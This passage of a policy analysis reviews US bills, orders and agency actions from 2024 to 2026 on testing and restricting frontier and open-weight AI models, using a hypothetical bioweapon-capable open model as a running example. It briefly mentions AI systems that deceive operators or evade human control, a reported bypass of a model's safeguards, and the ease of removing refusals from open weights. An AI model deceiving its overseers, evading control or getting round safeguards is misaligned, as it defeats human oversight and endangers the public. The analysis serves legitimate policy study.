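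Joe Manchin, an independent from West Virginia who chaired the Senate's energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* in July 2024. The case for the bill rests on the department's 17 national laboratories, which have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers according to its text, and on classified data about nuclear weapons that nobody else has. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, mostly for building AI, including at least eight research centres and new models for science and national security.

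One part of it resembled the later 2025 bill. The department would have run a programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI systems, in consultation with the Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies. The listed risks included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malware, and systems that deceive their operators or act against human intentions. This list would have been a better guide to what to test in the example model than anything in the 2025 bill.

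The 2024 act did not require private developers to take part. It asked the department to develop ways to ensure that open scientific models are "released responsibly, securely, and in the national interest", but gave it no power to delay a release. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the act applied mainly to the government itself and is now defunct. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, by contrast, would compel developers to take part, but it gives the department no money to test their models.

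The main alternative in 2025 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. The Foundation for American Innovation considered CAISI "a far more natural home" for evaluations because it already worked with the developers and the national laboratories. The foundation also argued that the government had settled on voluntary testing when it created CAISI, and that this was healthy. This second argument is more against compulsory testing than against the Department of Energy, since Congress could require testing at either agency.

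The department's experience with classified information suits it to testing AI models for weapons risks. It is much less suited to testing for the other risks the bill lists, because weapons laboratories have no special knowledge of civil liberties or the job market.

### Blackburn's draft and the ATOMIC Act

The programme reappeared in a much larger proposal by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Her office announced the draft, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026 (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It is almost 300 pages long and covers subjects from copyright to the electricity bills of people who live near data centres.

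The sixth title of Senator Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act adopts nearly all of the Hawley–Blumenthal programme. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a programme of the same name at the Department of Energy, with the same duty to provide information on request and the same ban on deployment until the developer complies. The law firm Fox Rothschild confirmed in *Trump America AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026) that the draft keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. The office's summary mentions no pass mark, so the example model's developer could apparently cooperate, receive a bad result and still publish the model.

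The draft differs in a few useful ways. Most of it would take effect 180 days after enactment, by which time developers should have a programme to join. Before deploying a product in the United States, foreign developers would also have to name an agent there to receive legal papers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. An American harmed by a Chinese open model could then sue its developer more easily if the developer complied, though a company that only posted its weights from abroad might not comply.

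Senator Blackburn's draft would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law, and the foundation complained that it did not explain why the country needed two evaluators. An outline her office had published in December 2025 suggests a reason. It would have created an institute at NIST for unclassified evaluations, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, alongside the Department of Energy programme, where the 2025 bill calls for classified testing. This division is reasonable, though a developer might have to put the same model through both sets of tests.

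A narrower House bill followed in July 2026. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reported that Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, had introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks only. The programme would last seven years, like the Senate's, and would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. That threshold would exempt universities and most start-ups, however large their models. Unlike the Senate bill, the House bill includes protections for trade secrets. But its tests would not reveal the example model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

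Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill has not advanced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill remains pending until this Congress ends in January 2027. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. By then they had sponsored at least three AI bills together, including one on chatbots for children and one on copyright, so they may have been seeking a vote on a different bill.

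## Federal testing without a licensing law

While Romney's group was working on its licence, the Senate's AI working group was preparing a roadmap for legislation, which it published on 15 May 2024. The working group's members were majority leader Chuck Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They suggested subjects for the Senate's committees to legislate on, but proposed no licence and included no bill text. Congress passed no law on the release of frontier models in the next two years, and in June 2026 the executive branch began restricting releases without such a law.

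### The roadmap of May 2024

In its roadmap, the working group accepted that compulsory pre-deployment evaluation might sometimes make sense and encouraged committees to work out when the law should require it. The roadmap named no threshold, agency or type of model, although Romney's group had made proposals on most of those points a month earlier.

The working group asked committees to study the consequences of different release choices, ranging from closed models to fully open-source ones. That range is more realistic than a choice between open and closed. But the group took no position on whether any model was too dangerous to publish.

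The fullest reply was *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute welcomed the group's suggestion that committees consider "a capabilities-based AI risk regime", and the group's advice to use proxy measures where tests could not yet measure capability directly. Training compute is the obvious proxy. But the institute complained about delay. The Senate had needed a working group because general-purpose models do not fit any one committee's jurisdiction, yet the roadmap handed the problem back to the committees.

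The Future of Life Institute wanted to require a licence to distribute any model that met at least one of several thresholds. Its examples were 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that make up training text) or a given score on a test of capability. These thresholds would have covered a dangerous model trained with 0.9×10^26 operations, which both Senate bills would have missed. They would also have covered many ordinary models. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, so that model would have needed a licence even though its training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

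### Two bills in the Commerce Committee

The Commerce Committee already had a bill that regulated uses of AI instead of models. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) in November 2023. As introduced, its strictest duties applied to "critical-impact" systems, which make important decisions in criminal justice, critical infrastructure or identifying people without consent by their faces or other physical traits. An organisation deploying such a system would have to assess its risks at least 30 days before releasing it publicly, and certify for itself that the system met Commerce Department standards. Organisations using AI for decisions in areas such as housing, jobs or credit would have to file reports.

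S. 3312 had no separate rules for open models, and because it focused on uses, it would not have affected most of them. The example model has no fixed use when its developer posts the weights. If an electricity company later used it to run part of the grid, that company would have the main duties. Someone using it to make a pathogen would not be working in any of the listed fields, and would be unlikely to file an assessment even if they were.

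Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 with Young, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado. The bill would have made the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, permanent in law and directed it to develop voluntary tests and standards for companies. Developers would not have had to submit any model for testing, whether open or closed.

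The committee approved both bills, with amendments, on 31 July 2024. Neither reached a vote of the full Senate before that Congress ended. The approvals are evidence of support for voluntary standards, but they did not test support for licensing, because neither bill proposed it.

### CAISI's voluntary tests

The institute could start work without S. 4178. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not let the government block a release, and companies that had not signed one had no obligations to the institute.

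Open weights are easier for the government to test in one way, because anyone can download them after publication. CAISI examined several of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models in September 2025 without needing an agreement with DeepSeek. Once a model is published, though, the government can only use test results to warn people about it.

The warning does little good if nobody sees it, and by late 2026 the office had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A private report can still help the developer of a hosted model, who can fix the problem for everyone at once, but people who have already downloaded an open model need the report too.

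The office also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

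### The June order and the Anthropic models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made cyberattacks the government's priority. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order set no compute threshold, and its test did not cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

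Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

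Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But the final order said that nothing in its section on frontier models should be read to authorise mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. That wording covers open releases as well as closed ones, but it applies only to this section and does not change officials' powers under other laws.

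Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had some of them removed and was available to far fewer customers. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

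Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that might help with cyberattacks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information came from a researcher at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

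In late June the department let named organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the restriction on both models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the restriction the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

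The shutdown worked because Anthropic had not released the weights. The company had made Fable widely available that same week, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), but it could still cut off every user within hours.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on a rule that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without a judge's approval or a public announcement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that the rule applied. The letter cited a provision on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners of all nationalities. It also treated the use of a hosted model as an export.

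Under American rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export." But people who use Fable through Anthropic's servers receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has taken the view that potential access to technology is not a release.

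The government's best reply is that a rival could distill Fable by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If distillation can reproduce much of Fable, then access to the model is a little like access to its technology. In response, the Harvard Law Review pointed to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, but the rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the machine-readable form as a deemed export. On 23 June, a company sued to challenge the restriction, partly on these grounds.

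The legal position is almost reversed for open weights. Giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology, so the government could more easily show that sending them abroad was an export. But the rules exempt software that its developer has already distributed widely. Reddie noted that open-weight models had so far not been subject to export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. The Biden administration had created an export control category for the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

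The government would therefore have to act before publication, when the exemption is harder to claim. But a developer could argue that the exemption protects the act of publishing as well as material already public. The developer could also make the free speech argument from *Bernstein*, another case about export licences.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

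OpenAI agreed. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it was limiting the launch "at their request" and had shared the partners' names with the government. It also said this was not how it preferred to release models. The limits ended in early July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

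A White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying no such permission was necessary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This was legally correct, since no statute or public order required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market with one letter, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by refusing to wait.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had supported the Romney bill, called the June restrictions "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme." The description fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because the letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement. But a licensing law would normally set out what companies had to do to get a licence and how they could appeal, whereas neither company had a published standard to meet.

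ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed letting senior officials halt a model immediately in these emergencies. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. If a court treated weights as speech, such an order would be easier to defend than a secret letter, because the government would have to go to a judge. Officials could still stop the example model only if they knew about the release in time.

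### Open weights under the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about its treatment of open weights only from people who described it to reporters after a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August.

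Three news reports agree that the framework exempts open models. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports the same about American open models, and adds that the government would ask for closed models only if they had state-of-the-art hacking ability. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, cites sources who said officials had told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would be spared too.

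Three news organisations reported the same exemption, which is good evidence that it exists but weaker evidence of how it works, since their sources were all anonymous and may have attended the same meeting. For instance, it is not publicly known how the framework would treat a model if a company sold access to it for six months and then published the weights. The model might count as closed, in which case the company would be asked for it before the first release, or it might count as open.

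The administration has not publicly explained the exemption, but its officials' other statements hint at some of the reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support it in the United States. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Dahlkamp and colleagues described an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the country lost the AI race to China. They also noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones.

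Open models' weaker hacking ability is a poor reason to exempt them. If the framework covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, it already excludes weaker open models. An exemption would affect only the open models that are good enough at hacking to qualify, and those are the ones for which a test would be most useful.

The case for exempting Chinese models is stronger. The United States can't make a company in Beijing join a voluntary programme, and it can download and test the weights once they are public. American developers could also have fairly complained if the government had asked them to wait while their Chinese competitors published freely, although this concern about fairness between companies does not make an American open model any safer.

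The exemption was a setback for Amodei, as The Straits Times noted, because he wanted compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company's closed models compete with cheaper open ones, so he had a commercial as well as a safety reason to want this. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite side, arguing that open models help security. Nvidia publishes open models and sells chips for running them. Some officials in Washington had considered restricting open weights, so the exemption also settled an argument within the government, at least for a time.

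Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat from New Jersey, argued in November that the voluntary approach could not replace national security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He had introduced a bill a week earlier to make those reviews compulsory. Industry executives had told Ramkumar that skipping a voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety problems came to light afterwards. This pressure may be enough to make OpenAI or Anthropic take part, but it does not apply to an open developer whom nobody has asked.

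The exemption also gives up the main benefit of the June order, which is that selected companies get early access to a model so that they can repair their systems before attackers have it. Those companies need the head start more with an open model, because its developer cannot block an attacker's account later. A developer could still offer early access on its own initiative, but the framework apparently gives it no reason to.

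### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that day. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

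Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open weights, signed the accord. An auditor might criticise either company for releasing a dangerous model, and the board might listen. But the reported terms cover how a company supervises itself, and they give nobody outside it the power to stop a release. Universities, start-ups and foreign developers are not parties to the accord.

### Which of these could the example model's developer ignore?

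Suppose the example model's developer is an American start-up that plans to publish the weights on 1 December 2026. The start-up has not signed the accord or any agreement with CAISSI, so it has no obligation under either, even a moral one. The August framework does not cover the model either, because it is open and because its dangerous ability is in biology. The start-up can lawfully ignore all three. Even if it had trained a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, it could lawfully have declined to submit that model.

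The developer could also refuse a request like the one OpenAI received. Officials might retaliate, for example by withdrawing government contracts, but the developer would break no law by publishing.

If, on 25 November, the Commerce Department sent the developer a letter like Anthropic's requiring a licence to export the weights, posting them online without one could be a crime, since anyone abroad could download them. A wilful violation of the export laws can bring up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in the 2024 bill. The developer could apply for a licence or challenge the requirement in court, where it would have good arguments, but it would be reckless to publish the weights before getting a licence or a ruling.

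The export letter is therefore the only one of these measures that could have kept the example model private against its developer's wishes. Its legal basis is also the least certain. Anthropic's draft bill would stop the government from using the letter this way by allowing only a federal judge to suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Even if the courts upheld such letters, the department would have to know about the model before 1 December, and neither the June order nor the August framework requires the developer to tell the department about it.

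## The FRONTIER Act and the Senate proposals to block unsafe models

In the second half of 2026, Congress worked on a design between a licence and a voluntary test. A developer could release a model without permission, but the government could block the release by showing that the model poses a grave danger. The fullest version is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Several senators were negotiating over similar powers, and Anthropic drafted its own bill.

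Obernolte and Trahan took the bill from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. The whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so they split it into smaller bills and put the rules for the most powerful models in a separate one.

### Three sizes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft on Rep. Trahan's website misprints this figure as 10×26, but her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it correctly. A model of any size trained only on genetic sequences to design viruses would fall outside the bill, because it could not do a wide range of tasks.

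A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill would therefore not cover a model just under the threshold until Congress passed another law.

The developer's duties depend on its size. Saxena wrote that the bill sets obligations according to what a system can do, but the text sets them by computation and money:

| Developer of a covered model | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
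|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed assessor |

A start-up that had spent a few hundred million dollars on the example model would be in the first row, with the lightest duties.

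It is unclear whether the bill covers a graduate student who retrains an open model on chemistry papers. The bill adds the computation of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, so her version is a covered model. But it defines a developer as an entity that trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and she used a tiny fraction of that. If the bill does cover her, she mostly has to publish a report, much less than the 2024 Senate bill would have required of her.

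### The bill's words on weights

The FRONTIER Act does not exempt open models, and its drafters clearly had them in mind. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes releasing a model for download better than offering a chatbot. Large developers must also protect their "nonpublic model weights", which implies that other weights will be public.

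The bill also lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. If a company sold access to a model for a year and then decided to publish the weights, it would usually have to produce a new report. Under the 2024 bill, such a company could have claimed that the government had already reviewed the model.

However, the developer only has to publish this report "before, or concurrently with" the release. The report must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its safety framework. Only large developers need a framework, though, so a start-up might have nothing to report about biological weapons. A developer may also black out details to protect public safety, as long as it sends the full version to the Under Secretary.

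Large developers face a stricter rule, which could block some open-weight releases before they happen. A large developer must write and publish a framework for deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, and must comply with it. If the framework forbade releasing the weights of any model that could help with a biological weapon, releasing them would break federal law, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction before the release.

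However, the company writes the framework and can change it. It has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification, and the weights could be online by then. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for these frameworks and might use them to require a firm rule on open release. The bill neither requires nor forbids this, and a developer would probably challenge such a requirement as a de facto licence.

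### Licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that assess developers, which it calls independent verification organisations, rather than the developers themselves. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for how it will judge a developer's safeguards.

An assessor reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The assessor judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. For an open model, that means putting a value on everything people might do with the weights. One assessor might value cheap medical research much more than another does, and the bill includes no method for settling the difference.

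The developer has 14 days to reply with the changes it plans to make, and the assessor has another seven to judge whether they are adequate. The assessor cannot stop a release, but if it decides that a failure of a model's safeguards poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of assessment, welcomed the bill. Fathom (2026) argued that a competitive market of assessors, "accountable for real-world outcomes", would keep up with the technology better than a test written into law. The bill holds assessors accountable by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix.

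This incentive would work well for frequent failures, but biological attacks are rare, so a lenient assessor could approve risky models for years before anything exposed its leniency. Meanwhile, the developers who choose and hire assessors might prefer lenient ones. The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a seriously injured victim, or the family of someone who died, can prove wilful misconduct.

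### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack itself, or evading human control.

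The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if there is no time. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings on the facts at that time.

Whether this power could stop an open release depends partly on the meaning of "imminent", which ordinarily suggests that people are about to die. Someone who downloaded the example model would still need materials, a laboratory and perhaps months of work to hurt anyone. A developer could therefore argue that no catastrophe was imminent on the day it posted the weights, let alone the week before.

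The government could reply that the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can be imminent even if the deaths it could cause are not. Once a developer has set a date for publishing the example model, the risk from publication is arguably impending. This is the better reading of the text, but a Secretary who wanted to avoid a lawsuit might still wait for stronger evidence. Fathom supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

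A second phrase could cause more trouble, because the model's help with a weapon must be "assistance that is not publicly available". If another open model already gives the same help, the developer could argue that the assistance is public. It could even argue this about its own model soon after posting the weights. But a separate clause excludes information available elsewhere only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". A judge would probably read the two together and disregard what other AI models can do. The 2024 bill disregarded only models above its threshold, so this version closes a gap, though the wording could be plainer.

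### Who would have to obey an order

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Courts use similar wording in injunctions, usually to stop a company from getting someone else to do what a judge has forbidden it to do.

A website hosting the developer's official download page could fall within that phrase if it kept the page up after learning of the order. The 2024 bill did not clearly reach hosts. The FRONTIER Act might also help block foreign models, since an order against a Chinese developer could require an American site to remove the developer's page. But the order would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and posted his own copy, because he is acting alone.

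An order under the bill also applies to any model that someone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from changing a few weights and releasing the result under a new name. But it does little about altered copies made by the public, because the order doesn't bind the people who make them.

Breaking an order carries a civil fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum in the 2024 bill, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

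### The example model under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the act is fully in force and the example model's developer is a start-up that has spent too little to need a framework or an assessor. On the morning of 1 December, it lawfully posts the weights and its report. An official reads the report an hour later, and by the afternoon the Secretary has served a provisional order without notice. The start-up and the hosting site take the file down by evening, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and pass it on.

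A very large company such as Meta, by contrast, would have an assessor with access to its records. If the assessor sees test results on 16 October showing that the model gives real help with a biological weapon, it refers the matter to the Secretary by 19 October, and the Secretary serves a provisional order the next day. The company asks for a hearing on 30 October, and the Secretary must decide by 29 November. A final order on 1 December keeps the weights private until 1 March, and the Secretary can renew it for as long as the danger remains.

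The FRONTIER Act could therefore have stopped the release of the example model, but probably only if one of the richest developers had made it. Those companies already have the most to lose from a disaster and the most people checking for signs of one. A developer's wealth is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford an assessor but a poor guide to whether its weights are dangerous, because anyone who downloads them gets the same capability whichever company trained them.

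The bill could even reduce the government's power in one respect. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department therefore could not give that risk as its reason for a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. It could try to avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival, but a court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

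### The case for going to a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act before a judge reviews the decision. The developer can have a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must justify the order, but it cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final one has replaced it. The only exception is a claim that the act itself is unconstitutional. In the Meta example, the final order would come on 1 December, six weeks after the suspension began. The judge would then decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that lets many debatable decisions stand.

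Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, and show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds, so the bills differ mainly on who decides. ARI's plan for a 72-hour halt falls between the two.

The unexplained letter to Anthropic in June gives supporters of court review their best argument, because a judge would have made the department produce its evidence and let the company answer it. Court review also lowers the risk of political misuse, because an official who dislikes a company has to convince a judge the official cannot fire. And if weights count as speech, the *Freedman* ruling on film censorship supports court review.

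Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency they can do so without hearing from the other side, so the usual objection that courts are too slow is weaker than it sounds. Judges' lack of expertise is a more serious problem. A judge who has never run a biology experiment would have to decide whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, possibly from classified evidence that the developer could not see. Judges handle difficult science in patent and drug cases, but they usually have months to do it.

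For open weights, when the government learns that a model is unsafe matters more than whether a judge or a Secretary decides to block it. In the start-up's case, nobody in government had a reason to look at the model before it was public.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The most powerful people working on this design were three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were negotiating a bill in September 2026. Thune was by then the majority leader, and Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee. Thune and Klobuchar had written the 2023 bill on AI in critical systems, which largely did not regulate the release of general-purpose models.

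Their new plan went much further, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, so the developer would have to bring the lawsuit, as under the FRONTIER Act. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

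They also planned a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the example model's developer knows that a user can remove its refusals in an afternoon, publishing the weights and relying on those refusals looks like a breach. Leaving virology papers out of the training data might satisfy the duty, if the model then doesn't help with pathogens. But a duty of care usually works through a lawsuit or a fine after something has gone wrong, so it would mostly deter companies with money to lose.

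The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. That list leaves out companies better known for open weights. By late 2026 the example model might not rank among the most advanced in general ability, in which case a bill limited to those models would not cover it, even though it could still help someone make a weapon.

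The senators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said he was working with her and Thune on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats. He had cancelled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which safety groups opposed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They wanted more scrutiny of models before deployment, but the letter did not mention open weights.

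The FRONTIER Act would limit how states could regulate open models. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop states from requiring developers to get outside approval, such as a licence, before releasing a model. A flat state ban on publishing certain weights might survive, because it involves no disclosure, audit or report, but affected developers would sue.

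### Twenty-one days or forty-five

A group of Senate Democrats wanted the government to have access to AI models before their public release. Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the first of two bills, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), in July. It would require developers to give a model's weights to the NSA at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

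Warner's bill defines a frontier model without a compute threshold. Its text (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Like the definition in the 2023 executive order, it would cover the example model even if the developer had trained it to refuse every question about pathogens. It would also cover the model just under 10^26 operations. But developers would have to work out for themselves what someone else could turn their models into, and a cautious lawyer might say that almost any capable model qualifies.

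PolicyRisk describes a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model remains available without the required access. Published weights stay available on other people's computers, so the fine, read literally, would grow indefinitely. A court would more likely count only the days until the developer took down its own copy, and the fine would then be small for a company that wanted the weights to be public.

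Warner's second bill lengthened the period to 45 days and would have created an AI Safety Board. He introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, in September with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Cruz blocked it later that month. In an interview with Grube, Schatz argued that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (*Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

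Early access works better for open releases than emergency powers do. If the example model's developer planned to publish on 1 December, the government would have the model by 17 October under a 45-day rule, or by 10 November under a 21-day rule. Its experts could remove the model's refusals themselves, test the modified version and persuade the developer to change its plans. Hospitals and laboratories could also prepare before the release.

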